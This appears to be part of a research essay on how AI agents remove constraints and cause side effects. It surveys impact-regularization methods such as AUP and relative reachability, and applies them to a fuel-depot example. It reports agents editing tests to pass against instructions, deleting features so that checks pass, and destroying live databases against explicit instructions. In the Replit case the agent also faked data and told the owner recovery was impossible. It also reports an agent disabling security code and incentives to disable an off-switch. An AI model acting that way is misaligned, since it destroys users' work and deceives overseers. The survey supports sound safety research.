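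Simplifying code can unintentionally remove a constraint. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six older models to simplify short programs or speed them up, and told them to return the original if they could not do so safely. The researchers then ran the old and new versions on up to 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. The share of rewrites that behaved differently ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Not all of these had lost a check or a rare branch, so the share that lost a constraint is presumably lower.

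About 22% of the faulty rewrites passed all the existing tests, which may be the more important result. Those programs were small exercises that came with tests. In real projects, Moran (2026) found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java and 27% in Python. An agent could remove a constraint in the remaining lines without causing any existing test to fail.

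Evidence about security checks is mixed. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examined models that repeatedly repaired the code that sets up cloud services. Of the correct security settings that the repairs broke, 66% concerned access control, encryption or networking, and 6% concerned logging. That is worrying, although there may simply be more settings of the first kind to break. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found a near balance in 2,528 files that agents had reorganized, with new security warnings in 4.7% of them and fewer warnings in 3.5%.

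### When removal improves the score

Agents behave worse when removing or evading a check is the easiest way to succeed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in standard coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. A model could pass only by breaking these instructions, either by editing a test or writing code that satisfied the test instead of the specification.

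GPT-5 did this in 76% of the realistic tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer. When two tests contradicted each other, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, GPT-5's rate was 2.9%. The altered tests were bad constraints, so removing them would have done no harm in itself, but the models also disregarded a second constraint, the instruction to leave the tests alone.

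On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording of the task cut GPT-5's rate of misbehaviour from 92% to 1%. On the realistic problems, letting the model stop and ask for a person cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but did much less for Opus 4.1. Much of the misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the model has an acceptable way to report that it can't meet the target.

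These models are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured rates of similar cheating from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on five other sets of tasks generally became more common with each new release, up to the arrival of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These rates also depend on how easy it is to cheat on a task, so the rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

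*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested recent models to see what happens when somebody checks for lost functions. Wynter planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. For example, a new feature might print messages from a part of the program where the project forbids it. Agents had to fix the violations, but they could also remove one by deleting the new feature. The table shows how often they did so.

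| Model | Working alone | Told where the violations were | Told this, and warned about deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 runs | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The agents here kept the rule and deleted the thing it applied to, which is the reverse of the depot's problem, but the scoring error is the same. Counting only whether the violation was gone would give Fable 5.1, working alone, a success rate of 80%, when it had properly repaired 45%. Warning the agents about what they had deleted nearly solved the problem. Wynter's company sells the checker that gave the warnings, so an independent replication would be valuable. The check was also easy to write because a missing file is simple to detect, whereas there is no list of everything that the depot's unloading rule makes possible.

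### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which runs a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry notes that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. SFist (2025) reports that it then produced fake data and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent, but according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data.

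The agent appears to have disregarded the constraint, since the instruction was explicit and the agent could repeat it afterwards. Its explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. The agent may also have lost track of the instruction during a long session. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found 89 incidents in which an agent failed to keep track of its situation or of earlier instructions.

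In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only some of the data. Deleting a test copy would have been harmless, so the agent's mistake appears to have been factual, and a clearer label might have prevented it. In both cases, permissions that kept the agent out of the live database would also have prevented the loss, whatever the agent believed or ignored.

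Agents can also misread a constraint because its documentation is out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with old instructions that no longer matched the program. One agent, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to fit the instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to make agents follow the existing code stopped the rewrites completely. Another agent, Claude Code, never rewrote existing code. Recording the reason for a constraint therefore helps later reviewers only if someone keeps the record current.

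Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 reports from users of coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, 134 of which involved unauthorized, irreversible deletion. In another case, an agent disabled security code to get past failing tests. It is unclear how common serious incidents are, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each report.

### Rules without tests

Governments could copy some of these methods. They could suspend a rule before repealing it, which resembles Meta's block on access to data. An agency could also list the protections that must remain after a deletion, much as Wynter's checker tracked files, and have someone other than the reviewer check the list.

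A suspension would usually reveal much less than it does at Meta, where some systems receive billions of requests a second and a blocked request produces an error immediately. If the depot suspended its unloading rule, a skipped alarm test would produce no error. Families in Colorado who received fake ashes didn't know there was anything to report.

Most laws also have nothing like a test suite. The nearest equivalent is a file of past accidents and complaints, which a reviewer could use to judge whether each case would have ended differently without the rule. But if the rule has worked, the file will be short. Error rates measured in software can't simply be applied to regulations. Tests missed about a fifth of the faulty rewrites in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, and without tests almost all of them might have gone unnoticed at first.

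Developers can usually restore deleted code from a project's history within minutes, but a federal agency that wants a repealed rule back normally has to propose it again and invite comments. Colorado's funeral inspections were gone for decades. Lost data is more like a repealed rule than deleted code is, since the backups in the Opus 5 case recovered only part of it. Restoring the depot's rule would likewise prevent the next overflow but not undo one that had already happened.

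## How impact measures penalize side effects

A test, a permission or a list of files protects only what somebody thought to name. Research on impact measures aims for a penalty that works without such a list. Most of this research concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, an agent with an impact measure receives

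r − β · d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure, and β sets how much impact matters relative to the task.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the penalty's weight with two examples. A robot crossing a room saves a little time by walking through a vase, so a modest penalty is enough to make it go round. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

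### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if the agent causes every change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a certain square. It can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, and the agent is penalized for the difference. With most deviation measures, it therefore learns to take the dish off the belt, which is called *interference*.

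The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In another grid, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward of 50. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. If the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain, leaving the vase safe adds up to a penalty of 18. If the agent instead puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50 and loses only a few points before the vase breaks. Undoing one's own effects to reduce the penalty is called *offsetting*.

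*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third option, the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it collects the reward. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

This baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. To catch such harm, researchers use a model of the world to predict two futures in which the agent does nothing from now on, one with its latest action and one without it. The penalty then depends on the difference between these predictions, called *inaction rollouts*.

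Rollouts do not prevent every delayed side effect either. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The paper therefore recommends the ordinary inaction baseline for delayed effects, since the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home. Closing the door is a form of offsetting, which broke the vase in the conveyor belt example but prevents the damage here.

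### Three deviation measures

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. If we ignore travel time, this *unreachability* measure is 0 when the agent can return and 1 when it cannot. The measure doesn't increase with scale, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. An agent whose task requires one irreversible action can then take any number of others without further penalty.

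*Relative reachability*, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, it equals γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If y is impossible to reach, R is zero. With n possible states, the measure is

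d(s, s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0), summed over every state y.

Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing, and gains cannot make up for losses.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues (2019), replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of *auxiliary* goals, which it does not pursue but must remain about equally able to achieve. The goals can be random. If V_i(s) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i from state s, and there are m goals, then

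d(s, s′) = (1/m) Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|, summed over every goal i.

The absolute value means that the agent pays for becoming more capable as well as for becoming less so.

The *future-tasks* method starts from a reason why side effects matter, which is that we may want something else done afterwards in the same place. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable. In its simplest form, the bonus is proportional to

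Σ F(i) V_i(s), summed over every possible task i,

where F(i) is the probability of being given task i next and V_i(s) is γ raised to the number of steps the task would take. This version has no baseline, so it encourages interference. An agent might take food from a person because a later task could involve the food. A second version therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far. In a world without chance, it replaces V_i(s) with the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′), and the agent gets no credit for keeping open a task that would have become impossible anyway.

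To see how the measures differ, suppose a storeroom door is about to lock permanently, and a robot lunges to hold it open and knocks over the only vase. The robot may later have to do one of three equally likely tasks. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a task one step away is worth 0.9 and a task two steps away is worth 0.81.

| Later job | If the robot had done nothing | After the lunge | Change |
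|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.81 (two steps) | 0 (impossible) | −0.81 |
| Fetch a book from the storeroom | 0 (impossible) | 0.90 (one step) | +0.90 |
| Return to the charger | 0.90 (one step) | 0.81 (two steps) | −0.09 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |

Applied to these three outcomes alone, relative reachability counts only the two losses and gives a penalty of (0.81 + 0.09)/3, or 0.30. AUP also counts the gain and gives 0.60. The simple future-tasks bonus is 0.57 whether or not the robot lunges, because access to the storeroom offsets the losses, so it does not penalize the robot for the vase. With the baseline, the bonus after the lunge drops to 0.27, since only the charger still counts. The robot therefore loses 0.30, the same as under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show that relative reachability and the future-tasks method with a baseline always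 create the same incentives in deterministic environments.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, its operators will switch it off, after which it can achieve no goals. Disabling the switch makes it far more capable than this baseline. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this, while AUP penalizes it heavily. The drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out, is that penalizing gains also increases the penalty for improvements that people want.

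The original form of AUP also divides the total change by the total the agent could have achieved by doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. For the lunge, this gives 1.80/1.71, or about 1.05. Dividing also makes the weight, λ, easier to interpret. If reaching a goal ends the episode, every auxiliary value falls to zero and the ratio is exactly 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for the goal is then left with 1 − λ, so it will not finish the task if λ is greater than 1.

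### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on the sushi grid, the vase grid and a third grid in which a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside. The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (best) and hid this score from the agent.

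On the sushi grid, relative reachability and AUP scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines. Unreachability avoided interference with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could not return to the start whatever it did, so the penalty never changed. On the vase grid, most versions scored 0 with the inaction baseline because the agent put the vase back, and all did well with the stepwise baseline. On the box grid, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and AUP were close to perfect.

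An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid, so those two grids tested whether a penalty would introduce bad behaviour. Only the box grid tested whether a penalty would prevent any. The researchers also tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. A designer with a real task has no such score, so the results show how well each penalty can work with a good weight but not how easy it is to find one.

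Turner and colleagues used five grids. One had a box, one a vase on a belt, one a person pacing across the route, one an off-switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps, and one a pallet moving towards a person who should receive it. Most of the agents could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
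|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

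Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests. Relative reachability was tested with a different baseline and counted only losses, and the researchers expected it to pass all five with AUP's choices on both. The table is therefore better evidence for those choices than for AUP's way of measuring ability, and it doesn't show that auxiliary goals are better than reachable states.

A model-free, one-step version of AUP failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with disabling it on the next step, when it would still have the chance. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, that comparison yields a penalty of 1. Comparing with shutdown would yield a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996.

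Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to protect the box, probably because a wedged box gets in the way of many goals at once. If the agent's abilities were unrelated, it would probably need a huge number of random goals before one happened to involve the box.

The 2020 tests of the future-tasks method added puzzles in which the agent collects coins surrounded by boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent whose only bonus is for being able to return to the start loses that bonus at the first coin and has no further incentive to keep the boxes movable. It left both boxes stuck in the smaller puzzle and all three in the larger one, as did an agent with no bonus. The exact future-tasks method with a baseline caused no side effects or interference wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural-network approximation could run on that puzzle and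 left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck. On the sushi grid, the approximation interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

Krakovna and colleagues also tuned these agents without using a hidden score, so the same method could be used outside a laboratory. They chose the largest penalty weight at which the agent could still do its task (for the approximation, at which it earned at least 90% of the reward).

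### SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is feasible in gridworlds with dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a larger test environment, noted that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around this grid, creating or destroying cells for a reward, and its presence alone can disrupt a nearby pattern.

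*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four tasks in SafeLife. The hidden score measured how far the green cells ended up from the arrangement they would have reached without the agent. Random goals over a whole screen would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers trained a network to compress the screen into a single number and used one auxiliary goal, making that number large. The agents trained for at least five million steps. For comparison, some agents had no penalty, and others had a simple penalty based on how many cells differed from the start.

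| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | The simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
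| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, with no real loss of reward in three of them. The simple penalty did as well as AUP or better on side effects in the first three tasks, where little moves unless the agent moves it, so counting changed cells nearly gives the hidden score. In the fourth task, the world changed constantly, which should make a starting-state baseline fail. The simple penalty was useless there, and AUP's advantage was clearest.

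Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the reverse of the gridworld results, and the researchers could not explain why. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty weight. Training ended with a weight of 0.1; at 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and above that it stopped moving. The main comparison tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In a separate test with a new level in every episode, agents trained with AUP still caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty, and one setting did so without reducing the reward.

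*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife and described how hard it is to define a side-effect score that fits many settings. All these agents were small networks or lookup tables trained for a single game, so their results are weak evidence of how a current language model would respond to a similar penalty.

### Waiting for the true objective

Early papers on AUP argued informally for preserving abilities because the designer will probably get the objective wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken what it needs to pursue the new objective. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this situation as a game. The agent starts with only a probability distribution over its possible objectives and must decide how to act until a person reveals the true one, which it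 then pursues as well as it can. A taxi driver without a passenger faces much the same problem, and may wait where many likely pickups are close.

The paper proves that the value of any plan has two parts, the average reward it collects before the announcement and the agent's average ability, at that moment, to achieve whatever the objective turns out to be. If the announcement comes with the same probability p at every step, the best plan is to maximize an ordinary reward,

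(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here R̄(s) is the average reward for being in state s across all possible objectives, and V̄(s) is the average of the most the agent could achieve from there.

The same result can take the form of a task reward minus a penalty for lost ability, with a weight of p/(1 − p). This gives the weight a meaning that it lacked in the earlier work. If the designer expects to correct the agent after about ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. If the correction will take a hundred steps, the weight is 0.01. (These weights apply to the game's own penalty, so nobody can simply copy them into AUP.)

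This game penalizes an agent only for losing abilities and gives it a bonus for gaining them. The shutdown argument for penalizing gains does not apply here because the game assumes that the person reveals the objective at a time the agent cannot influence, so the agent has no reason to resist correction. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own abilities in an environment shared with people might prevent them from correcting it.

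To test AUP against this standard, researchers stopped agents after ten steps on the box grid and the pacing-person grid, then calculated how well each agent could do from there on 1,000 randomly generated objectives. On the box grid, the AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 780 objectives. On the pacing-person grid, it did better on 493, and the median difference was almost zero, though it won by larger margins than it lost. The researchers could not explain why the grids differed. Random objectives are a poor model of what people want, since hardly anyone would reward a robot equally for arbitrary arrangements of a room. When the objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the AUP agent did much better on both grids.

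Neither AUP nor any other existing method was derived as a solution to the game. The paper therefore explains what an impact measure should achieve, and the grids provide some evidence that AUP partly achieves it.

### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP's penalty to agents built on language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models, called overseers. The main agent gives each possible action a score U, and each overseer scores the same actions from its own perspective. To compute an action's penalty, the system adds up how far each overseer's score for that action differs from the same overseer's score for a designated safe action. It then takes the action with the highest value of U minus λ times the penalty.

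The system also adjusts λ as it runs. The user sets a tolerable rate of harm, α. After each step, the system observes the harm done, ℓ, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, each harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so λ stays level when one step in 20 does harm.

The test used *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from a collection in which people have labelled 13 kinds of unethical behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for harm, dishonesty, unfairness and similar faults. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

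| Setting | Rate of violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

Halving the violations in this game reduced the reward little or not at all, but getting them down to 6% lowered it by about a quarter. The method also kept the rate of bad outcomes near its target in a test on software changes. These results are encouraging for controlling an agent, but they are weaker evidence for impact measures themselves. A model counted the violations at every step, and the "safe action" was whichever option had the fewest. The system therefore already had a measure of harm, while the original research was meant to avoid the need for one.

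Other recent work detects side effects, or blocks actions that may cause them, without penalizing the agent for impact. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed over 95% of tasks but only 37% safely. The benchmark uses tasks selected because harm was likely, so these results are not an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of runs, respectively. This difference suggests that training can reduce side effects without making an agent less useful, though the benchmark did not examine how the models were trained.

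*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists several guards that check an agent's actions from outside. One of them, POLAR, blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It resembles the older unreachability measure, but bans such actions instead of penalizing them. It would presumably stop an agent from making an omelette, because breaking eggs can't be undone.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates agents by measuring their *empowerment*, roughly how much control an agent has over what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues explained in 2018 why penalizing a loss of empowerment, a seemingly simple alternative to the measures above, would miss some side effects. If an agent destroys one option and creates another, its empowerment may not change, just as the average of 0.57 did not change when the robot broke the vase and got into the storeroom.

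### The problems listed in 2021

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the problems that impact measures still had at the time. Later work has addressed some of these problems better than others.

One objection to using inaction as the baseline is that doing nothing may be dangerous. If a self-driving car on a motorway does nothing, it crashes. The baseline then includes that crash, so the impact measure does not penalize the agent for any damage the crash would have caused. Overman and Bayati avoid this by using the safest available action as the baseline, but their guarantee assumes that this action does no harm, and somebody has to identify it.

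Offsetting is harder to handle. Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects that are the point of the task, such as a saved vase, which the agent should preserve, from effects that are only a means to it, such as an open door, which the agent should undo. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) had suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. The objections are that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also hide later harm, that some tasks have no clear end, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Lindner and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent from undoing anything that follows from the goal, but they had no version of this for tasks without a distinct goal. A year later, Turner and colleagues still called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

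Rollouts have a similar gap. They usually simulate the agent doing nothing after its next action, so a robot that plans to jump appears to be planning to fall over. Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's actual plan instead. Overman and Bayati use no rollouts, so an overseer has to foresee delayed harm when it scores the action. Their guarantee allows for late reports of harm if each arrives within a fixed number of steps.

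Impact measures also have trouble in chaotic environments, where small causes have large effects. If a robot's movements eventually alter the weather, nearly every action has very different results from doing nothing, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting at all or is weighted too low to restrain it. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes, since a short walk changes tomorrow's weather but hardly changes the chance of a hurricane. AUP did well in the most unpredictable of the four SafeLife tasks, which is some reassurance. A language model that scores actions for harm would probably ignore the weather too, though the adventure game wasn't designed to test this.

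The weight is where later work has helped most. A common approach was to start high and reduce the weight until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer steps straight over it, from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. The SafeLife agents, which worked at 0.1 and froze somewhere above 0.5, give an idea of how quickly behaviour can change. With automatic adjustment, the user chooses a tolerable rate of harm instead, which is much easier to understand. Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 steps the average harm is at most

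α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes the safe action. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, a target of 5% guarantees no more than 16% after 100 steps and 5.1% after 10,000.

This method works only if harm is frequent enough to learn from. Every harmless step lowers λ, so if disasters are very rare, the agent becomes steadily less cautious until one happens. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions.

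Finally, an impact measure may not distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not fix this, because a weight high enough to prevent the poison would also shut down the plant. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so were free. AUP can account for such differences if the designer picks suitable auxiliary goals, but that requires the designer to know in advance what is worth protecting. The five overseers in the adventure game had instructions about what to protect, each covering one subject. If an action did damage that none of them noticed, their scores would not change and the agent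 would not be penalized.

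## Whether impact measures would stop harmful deletions

Researchers designed impact measures for robots and game-playing agents, and published attempts to apply them to laws or institutions are hard to find. The calculations below are therefore inferences from the published definitions, using a very small version of the fuel depot.

### Two safeguards and no way back

The depot has a second worker and an alarm, which each fail 10% of the time, independently. Operators make one dangerous error a year, so the yearly chance of an accident is 1% with both safeguards, 10% with one and 100% with neither. An accident destroys the depot permanently. This gives five states: both safeguards, worker only, alarm only, neither, and destroyed. The agent can delete a safeguard in a moment, and a state counts as reachable if the agent could ever get there, however long it takes.

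The results also depend on whether the agent can restore a safeguard it has deleted, and on whether the measure compares states immediately or as they would be after a year in which the agent does nothing more. The table gives the penalties for the first and second deletions under the stepwise inaction baseline, before they are multiplied by the weight.

| Can the agent restore a safeguard? | Look-ahead | Unreachability, first and second deletion | Relative reachability, first and second deletion |
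|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1.00, then 1.00 | 0.40, then 0.20 |
| No | One year | 0.99, then 0.90 | 0.43, then 0.36 |
| Yes | None | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Yes | One year | 0.09, then 0.90 | 0.07, then 0.72 |

The first row shows relative reachability. With both safeguards in place, the agent can reach all five states. After one irreversible deletion it can reach three, a loss of 2/5, and after the second it can reach two, a further loss of 1/5. The second deletion adds ten times as much risk as the first but gets half the penalty. The accident doesn't affect these figures, because the depot will eventually burn down even with both safeguards, so the destroyed state is reachable from every state.

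In the last row, the penalties increase with the risk. After a year, the four states in which the depot still stands are reachable with a probability of 99% if the agent deletes nothing, 90% if it deletes one safeguard and zero if it deletes both. The penalty is therefore 4 × 0.09/5, or 0.07, for the first deletion and 4 × 0.90/5, or 0.72, for the second.

If each state is an auxiliary goal, AUP gives the same figures as relative reachability, because no state becomes easier to reach. The simple future-tasks bonus falls by the same amounts if each state is an equally likely later task. In this model, the choice of measure therefore matters less than whether the agent looks ahead and what it knows about accidents.

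The good result in the last row depends on knowing the probabilities of 1%, 10% and 100%, which is demanding. An owner who had them could calculate protective value directly and put it in the objective. If the agent's model of the depot left out accidents, looking ahead would add nothing. The measure does have an advantage, because nobody has to list the pairs of rules that back each other up. The jump at the second deletion comes from simulating the depot, so a good simulator would catch combinations that a spreadsheet misses.

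### When deletion is the task

A robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but an agent with a deletion objective can't meet it without deleting something. Suppose the agent earns one point for each safeguard it removes. In the last row of the table, any weight between about 1.4 and 13.9 makes the first deletion worthwhile and the second not, which is what the owner should want if one safeguard is enough. No weight does this in the first row. With a weight of 3, for example, deleting one safeguard yields 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and deleting both yields 2 − 1.8 = +0.2, so the agent would delete both but never just one.

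This happens because the penalty mostly covers the change the owner asked for. *SafeLife 1.0* avoided a similar problem in its removal tasks by leaving the agent's goal cells out of its simple penalty. According to the paper, including them would amount to lowering the reward for the goals. The equivalent here is to leave the rulebook out of the description of the world and count only what happens at the depot. The four states in which the depot is standing then become one. With a one-year look-ahead, the penalties are 0.045 and 0.45, whether or not the agent can restore a rule.

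The repair requires someone to separate the task from its side effects. SafeLife marks the cells the agent should remove in red and the ones it should leave alone in green. The distinction is less clear for a rule. If the depot deletes the ban on afternoon unloading, more afternoon unloading is the purpose and the skipped alarm test is a side effect, but both are changes in what staff do between three and four o'clock.

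Impact measures may not prevent harmful deletions even when there is a clear separation between what should be removed and what should stay. In the SafeLife removal task, where colours made this distinction unambiguous, Turner and colleagues found that attainable utility preservation (AUP) prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

### Gains, losses and whose abilities count

A rule forbids things, so removing it usually lets somebody do more. Suppose two safeguards slow the depot's staff, who can refill a tank eight times a day with both in place, nine with one and ten with neither. The staff can't change the rules themselves. If the only auxiliary goal is to refill tanks, scored as a share of ten refills, a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty on the day the agent deletes both safeguards, while one that also counts gains gives a penalty of 0.2. That penalty might discourage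 the deletion, but it would be larger for rules that waste more of the staff's time, and those are often the best to delete.

Looking ahead helps, and so does adding a goal for the people next door.

| Goal, a year after the decision | Both kept | One deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: expected refills, as a share of ten a day | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Neighbours: chance that there has been no accident | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |

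If the measure counts only losses and averages them over the two goals, the penalty for the first deletion is 0.045, all of it from the neighbours' loss. The penalty for deleting both is 0.89.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed a method of this kind. Earlier measures asked how an action affects the agent's own future abilities. Theirs gives the agent a set of value functions, which describe how well other people could do from each state, and a probability for each function. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward proportional to

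Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), summed over every value function V,

where s₀ is the starting state. The minimum means that the agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains none for making them better off. "Caring coefficients" set how much other people matter relative to the task, and they can differ from person to person.

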